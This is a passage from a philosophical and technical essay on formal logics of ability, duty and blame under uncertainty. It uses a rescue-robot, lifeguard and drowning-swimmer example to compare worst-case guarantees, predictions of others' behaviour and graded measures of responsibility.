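If his aim is only to stay dry, however, he has a perfect strategy, which is to hide forever. Staying out of a bad state is called a safety objective, and a best strategy always exists for it in finite games of this kind. In the 1998 version of their paper, de Alfaro and colleagues show that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide for safety when the players' moves fix the next state exactly. They also coincide when chance events are involved. If harm is possible under a strategy, it happens after some finite number of rounds, so against some reply its probability is above zero. A strategy that avoids harm with probability one must therefore avoid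 it in every possible course of events. Because a best strategy exists, a player who can get arbitrarily close to probability one can also achieve probability one.

Harm happens at some definite moment, which also explains why a player always has a best strategy for staying safe but may have none for reaching a target. To limit the chance of harm, a player can pick an action in each state that keeps the expected harm level from rising. The chance of having been harmed by any given round then never exceeds the level at the start. The same policy isn't enough for reaching a target. If the runner hides every round, his prospects of getting home stay as good as ever, but he never gets home. To get there he has to take some risk, and since a smaller risk would always have been enough, he has no best strategy.

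So a duty to keep a person from drowning and a duty to get him ashore can have different formal properties, even in the same situation. The difference disappears if the rescue has a deadline. Zhang and Pang show that a best strategy exists whenever the target must be reached within a fixed number of rounds. In hide-or-run, if we count the runner as home once the thrower has missed, value iteration gives a guaranteed chance of 1/2 with one round, 2/3 with two and k/(k + 1) with k. Nine rounds are enough for 0.9 and ninety-nine for 0.99. Since real rescues have deadlines, the lack of a best strategy is mostly a theoretical problem. Without a deadline, the lack affects the ability clause only when θ exactly equals a level the agent can approach but never reach.

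### From logic to software

The 1998 paper also introduced Randomized ATL, a logic that can express the three strengths of success but no probabilities in between. Chen and Lu's PATL added the intermediate probabilities, and later writers have extended PATL with operators for responsibility, among other things. In 2012, Chen and colleagues published rPATL, which adds expected costs and rewards, such as a sensor's energy use. They also built software to check rPATL formulas, based on an existing tool, PRISM. The resulting line of tools, PRISM-games, originally handled turn-based games and has covered simultaneous moves since 2018.

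A small example from their paper shows how the formula works. Player 1 can move the game with probability 0.5 to a state that player 3 controls, where player 3 can either go on to the target or turn away. Players 1 and 3 together can therefore guarantee at least a 0.5 chance of reaching the target. Players 1 and 2 together can't guarantee any chance, because every route to the target passes through player 3's state, and player 3 might turn away.

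One of their larger studies examines a published algorithm for managing electricity demand among households that share a small local grid. The algorithm relies on each household following its rules. Chen and colleagues found that households may have a strong incentive to break the rules, and they proposed changes to remove that incentive. An analysis that assumed everyone would follow the algorithm could not have found this weakness.

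How long it takes to check an ability depends on the kind of guarantee. When one player faces an opponent, a computer can find the states where success is sure in time proportional to the size of the game. Finding the states where it is almost sure or limit sure takes time proportional to the square of that size. Questions about a particular probability threshold are harder. For turn-based games, Chen and colleagues place most of rPATL in the class NP ∩ coNP. Both "yes" and "no" answers to problems in this class have short proofs that a computer can verify quickly, though finding the proof may be slow. In practice, their software runs value iteration until the numbers have almost stopped changing.

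The threshold question is even harder when players move simultaneously. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known upper bound on the question's complexity is that of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Nobody knows how to do that efficiently in general. A robot on a beach has little time for such a calculation, so it would have to use approximations or an answer computed in advance.

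Brice and colleagues also point out that the usual semantics of PATL assumes a coalition acts as a single player, so its members can all base their choices on the same coin toss. In their example, two robots have to get through a narrow door while a guard scans one of them in each round. If exactly one robot crosses and the guard is scanning the other, the team succeeds. If both cross at once, they break and the team fails for good. After any other result, they can try again.

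With a shared coin, the robots can pick which one crosses in each round, so they never collide and they succeed with probability one. With separate coins, any plan under which both sometimes cross risks a collision. If each crosses with a small probability ε, their chance of eventual success is 1 − ε, so success is only limit sure. Two bystanders have the same problem if they might both jump in after the same swimmer and have no way to agree on who goes. PATL with a shared coin would overstate what they can do together.

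### Combining guarantees

Guarantees combine easily when they are certain, as with the father and the neighbour who each had a child to save. Logics of coalition power usually include a general rule of this kind, called the Cooperation axiom. If one coalition can ensure that ψ holds if φ does, and a separate coalition can ensure φ, then together they can ensure ψ.

In *Strategic Coalitions in Stochastic Games*, Naumov and Ros (2021) consider this axiom when the guarantees have probabilities attached. They show that the probabilities don't always multiply, so guarantees of p and q may not combine into a guarantee of pq. Their counterexample is a fair coin that Alice and Bob can't influence. Bob can "achieve" heads with probability 0.5 by doing anything at all. Alice can likewise achieve, with probability 0.5, the conditional "if the coin lands heads, it lands both heads and tails", because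 the conditional is true whenever the coin lands tails. If the probabilities multiplied, Alice and Bob together would have a 0.25 chance of making the coin land both heads and tails, which is impossible.

The correct rule gives p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative, so two guarantees of 0.9 combine into a guarantee of 0.8. The rule is easier to remember as adding the harm levels. If the father can hold his son's risk to 0.1 and the neighbour can hold her daughter's to 0.1, together they can hold the chance that at least one child drowns to 0.2. The earlier figure of 0.19 relied on the assumption that the failures were independent, which the guarantees do not ensure.

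With a threshold, being able to prevent each of several harms therefore doesn't imply being able to prevent them all. If θ is 0.1, each adult is able to prevent one child from drowning, but these guarantees don't make the adults jointly able to prevent every drowning. With ten such families, the harm levels add up to one, so the combined guarantee places no limit on the probability that a child drowns. A duty to prevent harm must specify whether θ applies to each person at risk or to everyone on the beach taken together, unless θ is zero, in which case the two are equivalent.

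Naumov and Ros doubt that anyone will find a simple and complete list of axioms for these games. One law they prove illustrates the difficulty. If all the agents together can ensure with probability 0.9 that at least one of three swimmers survives, then for some pair of those swimmers, they can ensure with probability 0.6 that at least one of the pair survives. This law follows more from facts about probability than from facts about strategy, and a complete system would have to include every such fact.

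They get a complete system, as long as every coalition has at least one member, by changing the model. In the new model, the whole system breaks down with some probability, and the agents' actions have to guarantee the result whenever it doesn't. This suits a float that always saves the swimmer unless its line snaps. A float that sometimes lands too far away fits only if the model counts a bad throw as a breakdown.

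### The case for ignoring what others will probably do

This view solves the main problem with requiring certainty. With θ at 0.3 or above, the robot has a duty to the swimmer, even though any attempt to save him might fail. A one-in-a-million chance that he gets tangled in the float's rope no longer removes the duty, because it adds only one in a million to the chance of harm. The view can also rank strategies that dominance reasoning leaves unranked, which gives the robot a reason to prefer a good float to a nearly useless one.

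This view does not require predicting anyone's choices. The probabilities in the model concern floats, currents and tired swimmers, which researchers can study through repeated trials. It is much harder to establish whether this lifeguard will get up from his chair today, and an agent that would rather not act has a motive to misjudge this. A guarantee also holds even if the others are lazy, confused or hostile. If the numbers in the table are right, a robot that throws the float keeps the swimmer's chance of drowning to at most 0.3.

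On this view, an agent with a duty can always keep the chance of harm within the threshold by its own actions, so it never fails to do so because someone else refused to cooperate. That fairness is attractive in a rule that may lead to blame or punishment, especially where some of the others are opponents, as when a guard is protecting someone from an attacker.

### The lifeguard as an opponent

Most people on a beach are not opponents, but PATL treats a bystander who would probably help the same as one who wants the swimmer dead. It combines everyone outside the coalition into a single adversary who knows the coalition's strategy and chooses the worst reply. De Alfaro and colleagues remark that when the thrower in left-or-right follows a fixed plan, it doesn't matter "how unlikely, intuitively, it is" that the opponent will pick the right counter-strategy. Randomising helps the thrower in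 that game, but it doesn't help the robot on the beach, because the lifeguard's worst reply to a call is always to ignore it.

Suppose that θ is 0.1 and that the lifeguard has answered every call for twenty years. The robot's guaranteed harm level is still 0.3, so it counts as unable to prevent the drowning and has no duty to do so. Yet if it called, the swimmer would almost certainly have only a 0.05 chance of drowning. The same problem affects every rescue that depends on asking someone else for help. Calling an ambulance is the most useful thing most people can do in most emergencies, but on this view it doesn't make them able to prevent the harm, because the dispatcher might hang up.

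On this view, adding people never increases what the robot is able to prevent, however helpful they are, and may reduce it. If a stranger arrives who could cut the float's line, the worst-case probability of harm from throwing the float rises, even if the stranger would never cut it. If a trained swimmer arrives who would gladly go in after the man, the robot's guaranteed harm level doesn't fall, because she might not go in.

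The lifeguard can use the same excuse. If he acts and the robot only waits, the swimmer has a 0.5 chance of drowning, so 0.5 is the lowest level the lifeguard can guarantee. With θ at 0.4, the robot has a duty to prevent the drowning and the professional lifeguard doesn't. With θ at 0.1, neither has this duty. Each can point out that the other might not act, although together they could reduce the chance of drowning to 0.05.

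A defender might reply that the robot and the lifeguard are together able to prevent the drowning, so they share the duty. This describes the situation better, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do on its own. If the robot has to do its part only when the lifeguard will do his, it needs some idea of what he will do. If it has to do its part regardless, it must call even when the lifeguard is asleep and the float would have been twice as safe.

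The other half of the schema, the default clause, also raises a difficulty. It concerns the chance of harm if the agent doesn't intervene, which depends on other people too. If we assume the worst about them here as well, almost everyone is in danger. The man wading in knee-deep water is safe enough if people leave him alone, but another bather might be strong enough to hold him under, so the worst-case chance of harm is far above any reasonable threshold. If the robot can reliably get him out, it then has a duty to drag him ashore, much as Asimov's robots dragged people out of the gamma fields.

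One could assume the worst about what others will do in the ability clause and use an ordinary estimate of the danger in the default clause. The robot would then leave the wading man alone, because the other bather is very unlikely to attack him. But that estimate is a prediction about how another person will behave, and if the robot can rely on such a prediction there, it could also rely on the lifeguard to answer a call.

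## The view that ability means success against the behaviour one expects

On this view, the robot may use a forecast of other people's behaviour to judge both whether the swimmer is in danger and whether it is able to save him. The lifeguard is part of the situation, rather than an opponent or a partner, and his behaviour has a probability just as the current's does.

### A formula that names its prediction

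Bulling and Jamroga built a logic for this view, called pATL (different from Chen and Lu's PATL). They point out that the other agents may be friendly or indifferent, and that even hostile ones may not know enough to choose the most damaging response.

They start from a simple idea, which is to count the others' possible replies and rate a strategy by the share of replies it succeeds against. But this amounts to assuming that the others act at random. A lifeguard who has answered every call for twenty years would get the same even odds as one who never looks up. So their formula includes an explicit prediction:

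- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(ω, p) γ is true in a state when the team A has a strategy whose success level for the goal γ is at least p, given that everyone else behaves according to ω.

The letter ω (omega) is a prediction symbol, which is a name for a forecast. The model specifies what behaviour each symbol stands for, so it can contain one forecast for a quiet weekday and another for a bank holiday. Two people who disagree about what the robot can do may only disagree about which forecast to use.

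The success level comes from a success measure, a function that takes the team's strategy, the prediction, the current state and the goal, and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the two versions that Bulling and Jamroga develop, the number is the probability that the goal comes true. Another possible measure gives a strategy 1 if it succeeds on every possible path and 0 otherwise. Under that measure, the formula with p = 1 is the original ATL formula, so the demand for a guarantee is a special case of their framework.

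Their example has two agents who move at the same time, each choosing between two actions. If both play their first action or both play their second, the result is r. If their choices don't match, the result is s. Neither agent can force r or s alone, because the other might make the wrong choice, though together they can force either. Now suppose that agent 2 has been seen to play its second action seven times in ten. Agent 1's prospects are then:

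| Agent 1 plays | Chance of r | Chance of s |
|---|---|---|
| its first action | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| its second action | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An agent that could not force any result can now bring about either result at level 0.7. If r is a harm, agent 1 can limit the probability of r to 0.3 by playing its first action.

Without the prediction, agent 1 could still toss a fair coin, which gives each result a probability of 0.5 whatever agent 2 does. Knowing agent 2's habits lets agent 1 raise the probability of the result it wants by 0.2, to 0.7. If the prediction is held fixed, tossing the coin has no advantage, but agent 1 loses the coin's guarantee of 0.5 by relying on agent 2's record. If agent 2 changes its habits, agent 1's plan may fail every time.

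In these games the agents' moves determine the next state exactly, so every probability comes from a prediction about what an agent will do. To model the beach, we can again treat chance as an extra player, but this time we give its moves known probabilities instead of assuming the worst case.

### Two meanings of "nine times in ten"

Suppose the lifeguard has answered nine calls in ten. Bulling and Jamroga give two readings of a prediction based on such a record. On the mixed reading, the probabilities apply to whole strategies, as if the lifeguard picked a complete plan at random and then kept to it. On the behavioural reading, they apply to actions in each state, so he picks again at random whenever the same state recurs.

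The readings differ once the robot can call more than once. If each call has an independent 0.9 chance of an answer, two calls both fail with probability 0.01. If nine lifeguards in ten always answer and the tenth never does, a second call leaves the chance of failure at 0.1. Which reading is right depends on why calls go unanswered. The robot should call again if the lifeguard was probably looking away, but reach for the float if he is probably asleep.

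If a mixed prediction gives every strategy of the others some probability, a team succeeds with probability one only if it has a guarantee in ATL's sense. Under a behavioural prediction, a team can succeed with probability one without such a guarantee. In one of Bulling and Jamroga's examples, agent 2 keeps the game in its starting state with a small probability in each round and otherwise lets it move on to the goal. Agent 1 succeeds with probability one but has no guarantee, like the snowball thrower in left-or-right.

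The behavioural reading is much easier to compute than the mixed reading, even though it involves probabilities over infinitely many endless paths. Once the prediction is written into the game, only one decision-maker is left, and Bulling and Jamroga show that checking a formula then takes time proportional to the size of the game multiplied by the length of the formula. The mixed reading requires summing over whole strategies, whose number usually grows exponentially. They prove that checking a formula under this reading is at least as hard as deciding whether most assignments of true or false to the variables of a logical formula make it true.

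A robot with little time to act therefore has a practical reason to prefer behavioural predictions. If it uses one carelessly, it may keep calling a lifeguard who is asleep. To prevent this, the model needs a separate state for when one call has gone unanswered, in which the next call is less likely to be answered.

### What counts as an attempt

*Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen 2011) extends stit logic with predictions that represent the agent's own beliefs. Broersen objects that choices never fail in ordinary stit logic. In his example, someone chooses to open a door, believing that nobody is holding it shut from the other side. She can be wrong about what others are choosing at the same moment, though not about her own choice. If somebody is holding the door shut, her action fails.

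In Broersen's models, each agent assigns a probability to every choice that each other agent has. The probabilities for any one agent's choices add up to one, and every choice actually open to that agent gets more than zero. "Nature" can be one of the agents. A choice's chance of success in bringing about a result φ is the total probability of the next states in which φ holds. A further operator expresses that an agent makes a choice whose chance of success, as the agent sees it, is at least c.

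Broersen calculates the probability of a next state by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices that lead to it. If a rescue needs two bathers to hold a rope and each has a 0.8 probability of helping, the probability that both help is 0.64. The calculation assumes that their choices are independent, which can be badly wrong when bystanders watch each other to see who moves first.

Broersen uses the chance of success to define an attempt. One might think that an attempt is any choice that may or may not succeed. But an action with a 0.3 chance of saving a swimmer has a 0.7 chance of not saving him, so it would be both an attempt to save him and an attempt not to. Broersen's definition avoids this by comparing choices:

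- An agent attempts φ when none of its other choices has a higher chance of achieving φ and at least one has a lower chance.

The size of the chance doesn't affect whether a choice is an attempt. Buying a lottery ticket can be an attempt to win the jackpot, even though it will almost certainly fail. Under the second half of the definition, no choice is an attempt when every choice has the same chance of success. The second half also prevents a choice from being an attempt at both a result and its opposite. The chances of the two always add up to one, so a choice could maximise both only if every choice gave the result the same chance.

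Broersen's definition of "attempt" is stricter than the ordinary meaning. Someone who buys one ticket when she could have bought two is not attempting to win in this sense, because the second ticket would have improved her chances. A robot that throws a float when a call would have been better is not attempting to save the swimmer, though anybody watching would say it was trying. The definition is closer to "doing one's best", which is arguably what a rescuer owes anyway.

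### The predicted harm level

Neither pATL nor Broersen's logic has an operator for duty, so the step to duty again comes from the schema, with the prediction in both of its clauses. The lowest chance of harm that an agent can reach under a prediction ω is its predicted harm level, E:

E(ω) = min over σ of P(h | σ, ω)

The agent is able to prevent the harm when E(ω) ≤ θ. If the lifeguard acts nine times in ten whatever the robot does, the swimmer's chances of drowning are:

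- waiting: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54
- throwing the float: 0.3
- calling: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105

The predicted harm level is 0.105, compared with a guaranteed level of 0.3, and the best action has changed from the float to the call. With θ at 0.15, the robot now has a duty to prevent the drowning, which it didn't have when it had to assume the lifeguard would behave in the worst possible way.

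The predicted level can't be lower than the guaranteed one because, as *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) notes, any bound that holds in the worst case also holds against the expected behaviour. For a given θ, then, anyone who has an ability on the worst-case view also has it on this one.

Some duties disappear because the default clause now uses the prediction too. For example, the robot no longer has to drag the wading man ashore. A helpful stranger on the beach now adds to what the robot can do. If the lifeguard expects the robot to call nine times in ten and otherwise wait, he can reduce the chance of drowning to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095 by acting, so he now has a duty even when θ is 0.1.

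These figures assume that a call doesn't affect how likely the lifeguard is to act, but people usually call in order to make him more likely to act. Suppose he acts nine times in ten if called but only twice in ten otherwise. The chance of drowning is still 0.105 if one calls, but it is now 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 if one waits. To represent this in either logic, the model must put the call in one state and the response in the next, because agents who move simultaneously can't react to each other. The same issue arises for real robots. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) argues that people base their decisions partly on what they expect a robot to do, and that a robot which ignores this when predicting their behaviour can make the interaction much less efficient.

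### A duty to attempt

Broersen's definition suggests a different kind of duty, a duty to attempt to prevent the harm. This duty needs no threshold for success, because the definition compares the agent's options with each other rather than with a fixed standard.

When the lifeguard acts nine times in ten and θ is 0.4, the schematic duty lets the robot choose between the float and the call, since both keep the chance of drowning below 0.4. When θ is 0.1, the schematic duty doesn't apply, because the lowest chance of drowning the robot can achieve is 0.105, slightly above θ. A duty to attempt requires the call in both cases.

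So a duty to attempt applies in more cases and requires more in each. The agent has to compare all its options and take the best, whereas any good enough option would satisfy the schematic duty. By itself, a duty to attempt also applies however small the chance of harm is. The robot would have to do whatever most reduces the wading man's 0.001 chance of drowning, which might mean standing next to him all afternoon. The duty would need something like the default clause to rule this out, and that clause contains a threshold.

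Some later work in the same tradition does derive duties from beliefs. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, give each course of events a value and each agent a set of probabilities. An agent "doxastically" ought (that is, ought according to its own beliefs) to see to something if every action with the highest expected value results in it. If survival is worth one and drowning zero, the actions with the highest expected value are those that give the swimmer the best chance of surviving.

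In their logic, an agent ought to bring about a result only if the result follows from the best actions in every course of events the agent can't rule out. So the robot ought to call, but it isn't true that it ought to ensure the swimmer survives, since he may drown despite the call. The logic also satisfies a version of "ought implies can": an agent is able to do knowingly whatever it doxastically ought to do.

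### Why rely on a prediction about people

*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) describes acting on merely probable outcomes as the most common case in everyday human action. Much of the uncertainty is about what other people will do. Drivers expect oncoming cars to stay on their side of the road, and patients expect surgeons to turn up. An agent that never relied on such expectations could prevent very little harm.

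A more general argument draws on Wedgwood (2023), *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, which quotes Bishop Butler's remark that "Probability is the very Guide of Life" and holds that theorists have found only one plausible account of how probabilities should guide us, through some kind of expected value. That account does not distinguish probabilities about people from probabilities about floats. Twenty years of answered calls may even be better evidence than a few trials of a float in calmer water.

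Ignoring good evidence puts the swimmer at greater risk of drowning. If the prediction is right, about 300 of every thousand swimmers in his position drown when the robot throws the float, and about 105 drown when it calls.

The obvious worry is that sometimes the lifeguard won't act and the float would have been safer. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014) observe in *Expectations or Guarantees?* that strategies designed for the worst case can do poorly in likely situations, while strategies designed for the expected case can do terribly in unlikely ones. They look for strategies that meet a strict limit in the worst case and also do well on average.

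Their example is a commuter who must reach work within an hour. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling reliably takes 45 minutes. The best plan is to try for the train, then go home and cycle if it is delayed three times in a row. This plan never takes more than 59 minutes and averages about 37.6 minutes.

We can adapt the idea to the beach by capping the guaranteed chance of drowning instead of the journey time. With a cap of 0.3, the robot has to throw the float. With a cap of 0.4, it can choose at random, calling the lifeguard one time in three and otherwise throwing the float, which lowers the predicted chance of drowning to 0.235. If there is time, the robot would probably do better to copy the commuter, calling first and throwing the float if the lifeguard hasn't moved after a few seconds.

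### Gloomy beliefs

The main objection to this view is that an agent may be able to shed its duties by thinking badly of other people. In Broersen's logic, the probabilities are whatever the agent believes. With θ at 0.15, a robot that expects the lifeguard to act nine times in ten has a duty to the swimmer, but one that expects him to act four times in five has none, since its best option leaves a chance of harm of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16, which is above θ. Broersen requires every available choice to get a positive probability, so the robot can't rule out a response, but it could still give that response a probability of one in a million.

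Optimism can also remove a duty, through the default clause. On a crowded beach, a robot might expect somebody else to go in after the swimmer, so the swimmer's chance of drowning if the robot does nothing seems to be below θ. An agent that wanted to avoid duties would do best to believe that people rarely answer calls for help but readily help without being asked. These beliefs are consistent, but holding both is grounds for some suspicion.

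A duty to attempt is harder to escape. If the robot thinks the lifeguard is asleep, throwing the float becomes its best option, so the duty requires it to do that. It would have no duty only if it believed that nothing it could do would make a difference.

The natural reply is that the evidence must support the prediction. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen rely on this idea informally, in an example based on the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs surgery, and the anaesthetic will kill him if he has eaten recently. He has, but his chart contains a mistake, so the doctor gives him the anaesthetic and he dies. In their model, giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if his stomach is empty and −1 if it isn't, while withholding it is worth 0. The doctor thinks his stomach is much more likely to be empty than not, so by her beliefs she ought to give the anaesthetic, although objectively she ought to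 withhold it.

They say that the doctor should not be held culpable because her belief was false but justified. Yet their formal definition doesn't require justification, so a doctor who didn't bother to read the chart and just assumed the patient hadn't eaten would have the same doxastic duty to give the anaesthetic.

The reply works only if we add the requirement to the schema, so that ω stands for the prediction that the agent's evidence supports. A robot then can't excuse itself by deciding that lifeguards are lazy. The robots behind the electric cables still have their excuse, because the evidence supported their mistake.

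Engineers build robots whose predictions depend on evidence in this way. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, a robot watches a person to learn whether they are paying attention to danger, and it plans differently around people who aren't. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a safety filter that adjusts a robot's caution to how uncertain a person's behaviour is. The method can be extended to recalibrate its predictions as new observations arrive, even if the person's habits change.

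One difficulty with the requirement is that a robot that never points its camera at the lifeguard's chair has no evidence that he is awake. The rule therefore has to cover evidence the robot could easily have obtained, which amounts to a further duty to look. The evidence may also support more than one probability. Lifeguards on this coast might answer nine calls in ten, while those at the end of a double shift answer eight. With θ at 0.15, the robot has a duty on one figure but not on the other.

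The case is harder when pessimistic beliefs are true. Suppose that the robot and the lifeguard both have long records of doing nothing, and each knows the other's record. With θ at 0.1, neither has a duty under the schema, just as when each had to assume the worst about the other, but this time each has followed the evidence. Each is excused by the other's inaction. A duty to attempt would at least require the robot to throw the float and the lifeguard to act, which would reduce the swimmer's chance of drowning from 0.9 to 0.3.

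## The view that preventability comes in degrees

The fourth view treats preventability as a quantity that increases with how much an agent can lower the chance of harm. It has no threshold, so it doesn't count the robot and the lifeguard as unable to prevent the drowning just because each correctly expects the other to do nothing.

### Blame as a difference in probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a measure of this kind for blame. It compares what an agent did with what it could have done instead. If P(h | a) is the probability of the harm when the agent does a, the difference between a and an alternative a′ is:

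δ(a, a′) = max(0, P(h | a) − P(h | a′))

The difference is zero if the alternative would have been no safer. The second ingredient is c(a), the expected cost of an action to the agent, which might be effort, time, distress or danger. One chooses a number N larger than the cost of any available action, and the degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is then:

db(a, a′) = δ(a, a′) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

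The degree of blameworthiness of a itself is the highest value this formula gives for any alternative.

Suppose again that the lifeguard acts nine times in ten whatever the robot does. The swimmer's chance of drowning is 0.54 if the robot waits, 0.3 if it throws the float and 0.105 if it calls. If none of these actions involves any sacrifice, a robot that waits is blameworthy to degree 0.54 − 0.105 = 0.435. A robot that throws the float is blameworthy to degree 0.195, because it could have called, and a robot that calls is blameworthy to degree zero.

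Now add some made-up costs. Waiting costs nothing, throwing the float costs 1, and calling costs 6 because the robot has to cross wet sand that damages its motors. For a robot that waits, the formula gives:

| What it could have done | Reduction in the chance of drowning | Extra cost | Blame with N = 10 | Blame with N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thrown the float | 0.24 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| called | 0.435 | 6 | 0.174 | 0.409 |

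With N at 10, the robot's degree of blameworthiness is 0.216, for not throwing the float. The high cost of calling reduces its blame for not calling. With N at 100, costs hardly matter, and its degree of blameworthiness is 0.409, for not calling. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no rule for choosing N. They call the size of the reduction for cost "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation.

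They include costs because of cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life but did nothing. His choice made the greatest possible difference to Tom's chance of dying, but people don't usually blame someone for refusing to die. If N is only slightly larger than the cost of Bob's death, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is close to zero.

The measure always applies to a particular harm. In another of their cases, six people will die if an agent does not pull a lever. If he pulls it, five will die anyway, and the sixth will die with probability 0.2. If he does not pull it, he is not to blame for the five deaths, but he is to blame to degree 0.8 for the sixth, provided that pulling the lever would have been no burden to him.

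The probabilities need not be the agent's own. Someone who drives after several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't want to use his estimate. For a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings, they would use the probabilities he would have had after reading them. The formula works with any probabilities, so the requirement that they fit the evidence has to come from outside it, as it did in Broersen's logic.

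Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't define preventability, but their measure suggests a definition. We can ignore the costs and compare the default course with the best action available:

degree of preventability = P(h | d) − E

Here d is the strategy of not intervening and E is the predicted harm level. For the robot, the value is 0.54 − 0.105 = 0.435, the same as its blame for waiting when actions are free. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use a default action when they define praise. If they instead compared Bob's conduct with every alternative, he would deserve full credit for Tom being alive on any day when he could have shot Tom and didn't.

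Their formula uses causal models, in which equations specify how each variable depends on the others, whereas the other views of ability use games. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two by building a game from a causal model. It shows that a group's choices are a cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. In the paper's example, a distracted driver approaches an obstacle, a detector signals to a driving assistant, and the assistant brakes in time. The detector and the assistant are each a cause of the safe result, because switching off either one would have led to a collision. The result therefore links causation to the ability to prevent an outcome when others behave as expected, not to the ability to prevent it whatever they do.

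### When the degrees don't add up

The measure works less well for groups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a community of fishermen whose stocks will collapse if more than a couple of them fail to limit their catch. They all overfish, and the stocks collapse. If each had good reason to expect the others to overfish, his own restraint would almost certainly have made no difference, so his degree of blameworthiness is very low. But if we treat the fishermen as a single agent, the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this mismatch "somewhat disconcerting" and leave how to divide the group's blame to further research.

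On the beach, the individual degrees instead add up to more than the group's degree. Suppose the robot and the lifeguard both do nothing, as each expected. The robot could have lowered the chance of drowning from 0.9 to 0.3, and the lifeguard could have lowered it from 0.9 to 0.5, so with free actions their degrees are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1. Together they could have lowered the chance only from 0.9 to 0.05, so the group's degree is 0.85. Individual degrees can therefore add up to much less than the group's degree or to more than it.

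### Prevention at a bounded cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use cost to reduce a degree that comes from probability. Cao and Naumov (2019), in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, measure the degree by cost alone. They extend Naumov and Tao's logic of blame with a limit s on what prevention would have cost:

- A coalition C is to blame for an outcome with degree s if the outcome occurred and C had a combination of actions, with a total cost of at most s, that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did.

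They introduce the idea with a real case. In October 2011, a van ran over a two-year-old girl, known in the Chinese media as Little Yueyue, in the city of Foshan. Eighteen people passed by before a stranger moved her to the side of the road, and she later died in hospital. Many people in China blamed passers-by in cases like this, but others thought helping was too risky. In an earlier case in Nanjing, a young man had taken an old woman to hospital after she fell, and a court ordered him to pay 40 per cent of her medical costs. The court reasoned that he had probably caused the fall, because otherwise he would have left sooner.

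In Cao and Naumov's model, three people pass a girl who needs medical help. Helping her costs ¥1,000 towards the medical bill, and ignoring her costs nothing. Either of the first two can save her, but the third arrives too late. If all three ignore her and she dies, the first two are each to blame with degree 1,000. They are also to blame with every higher degree, because an action that costs ¥1,000 also costs at most ¥2,000. The lowest degree that applies is therefore the informative one, and the higher it is, the better the excuse. The third passer-by is not to blame with any degree.

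Costs add up across separate coalitions. If the father can guarantee his son's safety at a cost of 10, and the neighbour can guarantee her daughter's at a cost of 20, together they can guarantee both children's safety at a cost of 30.

The two papers also measure sacrifice differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only the extra cost of the alternative over what the agent actually did, whereas Cao and Naumov count its whole cost. Suppose the first passer-by was on his way to spend ¥1,000 on a wheelchair for his sick child. Helping the girl instead would have cost no more than the wheelchair, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula wouldn't reduce his blame. Cao and Naumov think the whole ¥1,000 is probably the better measure here. They accept that counting only the extra cost makes more sense when someone has skimped on safety and a small additional expense could have prevented a tragedy.

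Cao and Naumov's operator grades ability by cost but still requires prevention to be certain. The robot on the beach is therefore not to blame to any degree, because no budget lets it rule out the drowning. We could instead ask how far the agent can lower the chance of harm within a budget. With the costs and the prediction used above, a robot with a budget below 1 has to leave the swimmer's chance of drowning at 0.54. With a budget of 1 it can lower that chance to 0.3, and with a budget of 6 to 0.105. Whether the robot "can" save him then depends on a limit on cost and a limit on the remaining risk.

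### The snowy junction

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) propose a way to divide responsibility so that the shares do add up. In their main example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. Each can brake, but the first would still fail to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The cars crash unless at least one stops. Neither brakes, so the crash is certain.

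To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib first assign a number v to each set of cars. It is the probability of a crash if the cars in the set do what they actually did and all the others do whatever makes a crash least likely:

- v(both cars) = 1, because neither brakes.
- v(first car) = 0.6, because the first car doesn't brake, while the second brakes but fails to stop with probability 0.6.
- v(second car) = 0.2, because the second car doesn't brake, while the first brakes but fails to stop with probability 0.2.
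- v(no cars) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because both brake and they crash only if both fail to stop.

The lowest of these numbers, 0.12, is the risk that remains even if both cars do their best. The rest, 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, is the attributable value, which is the total responsibility to divide. Mu and Najib illustrate this total with a single car that will certainly be late if it turns left and has a 0.2 probability of being late if it turns right. If it turns left, its responsibility for being late is 0.8, because it couldn't have avoided the other 0.2 of the risk.

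They then divide the total using the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory. Imagine that both cars start by doing their best and then switch, one after the other, to what they actually did. Each switch raises the probability of a crash, and we assign that increase to the car that switched. A car's Shapley value is the average of its increases over all possible orders:

| Order of switching | Increase from the first car | Increase from the second car |
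|---|---|---|
| first car, then second car | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
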